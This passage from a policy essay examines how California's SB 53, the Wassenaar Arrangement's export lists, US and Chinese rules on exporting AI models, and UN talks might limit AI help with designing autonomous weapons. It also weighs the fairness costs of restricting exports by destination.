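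Stuart Russell argues that a small group could use autonomous weapons to kill on a huge scale. His argument weakens this distinction, at least for weapons that target people. Legislators could respond narrowly by adding one risk to SB 53's list: giving anyone without government authorisation expert-level help with an anti-personnel autonomous weapon. Developers would then have to assess that risk and publish how they deal with it. The change would hardly affect ordinary robotics research, because SB 53 applies only to developers of the largest models, not to their users.

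Such an amendment would have limited effect. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report, so a developer could describe the risk honestly and accept it. If the model's weights are made public, the developer can act on test results only before release. Smaller models could fall outside the law altogether, because it defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

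### Export controls

Export controls are older than any of these laws and already cover conventional weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a forum in which 42 states agree on lists of military and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. France, India, Russia, Turkey and the United States belong to it, but China and Pakistan do not. The lists are not binding by themselves, so each government writes them into its own law and decides which exports to license.

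The munitions list includes drones for military use. It also includes software "specially designed or modified" to develop, produce, operate or maintain the goods on the list, and some software for simulating or evaluating weapons. A program written for designing missiles is therefore controlled, but an ordinary chatbot is not, even if a missile engineer uses it. If a company adapted the chatbot to its missile designs, the adapted version would probably be controlled.

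Controlling only specialised software is a reasonable way to handle dual use, since it spares the general models that millions of people use for other things. It becomes less effective as those models improve, because the control achieves little once a general model is just as useful to a weapons engineer.

Export control lists cover military goods and the technical information needed to develop or produce them. Governments wrote these rules for people who send blueprints abroad on purpose. If an AI model on a server in one country gave such information to an engineer in another, that might count as an export, but it is hard to say who the exporter would be, since the provider would not have known what the model would write and the engineer would only have asked a question.

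The Wassenaar lists exempt basic scientific research and anything already in the public domain. This lets universities publish robotics research without a licence, but it also exempts models whose weights anyone may download. The United States made the same exception in January 2025, when it issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models but not published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule.

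China has gone further by proposing export controls on AI itself. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry listed 23 AI technologies to be controlled, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that preventing misuse is one of the stated aims. A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would have a simpler licensing procedure. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

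Under the draft, a foreign arms maker could not obtain its own copy of a restricted Chinese model but could still ask the same model all its questions online. That makes the rule an odd limit on weapon design, and it makes more sense as a way to keep valuable technology in China. Online access does let the provider see the questions and cut off a customer, which nobody can do once a copy is abroad.

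At the UN talks, India and Armenia asked for something closer to an export rule for finished weapons. India wanted states to commit not to transfer autonomous weapons to terrorists and other armed groups, and to keep records that would help trace a diverted weapon. Armenia proposed that states assess, before a transfer, whether the buyer might use the weapons to commit serious violations of humanitarian law. When the chair deleted the clause on manufacture, he also deleted the draft's only ban on transfers.

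Unlike the other rules, export controls require a supplier to treat customers differently according to their location and sometimes their nationality, which conflicts with fairness. An audit comparing how often a model provider turned away users from different countries would find a large disparity, which the provider could not remove without breaking the law. The controls also burden people with no connection to weapons, such as a student in a restricted country who wants to build a fruit-picking robot. Governments can reduce that burden by controlling fewer products and quickly granting licences for harmless uses, but they cannot eliminate the unequal treatment while they restrict exports by destination.
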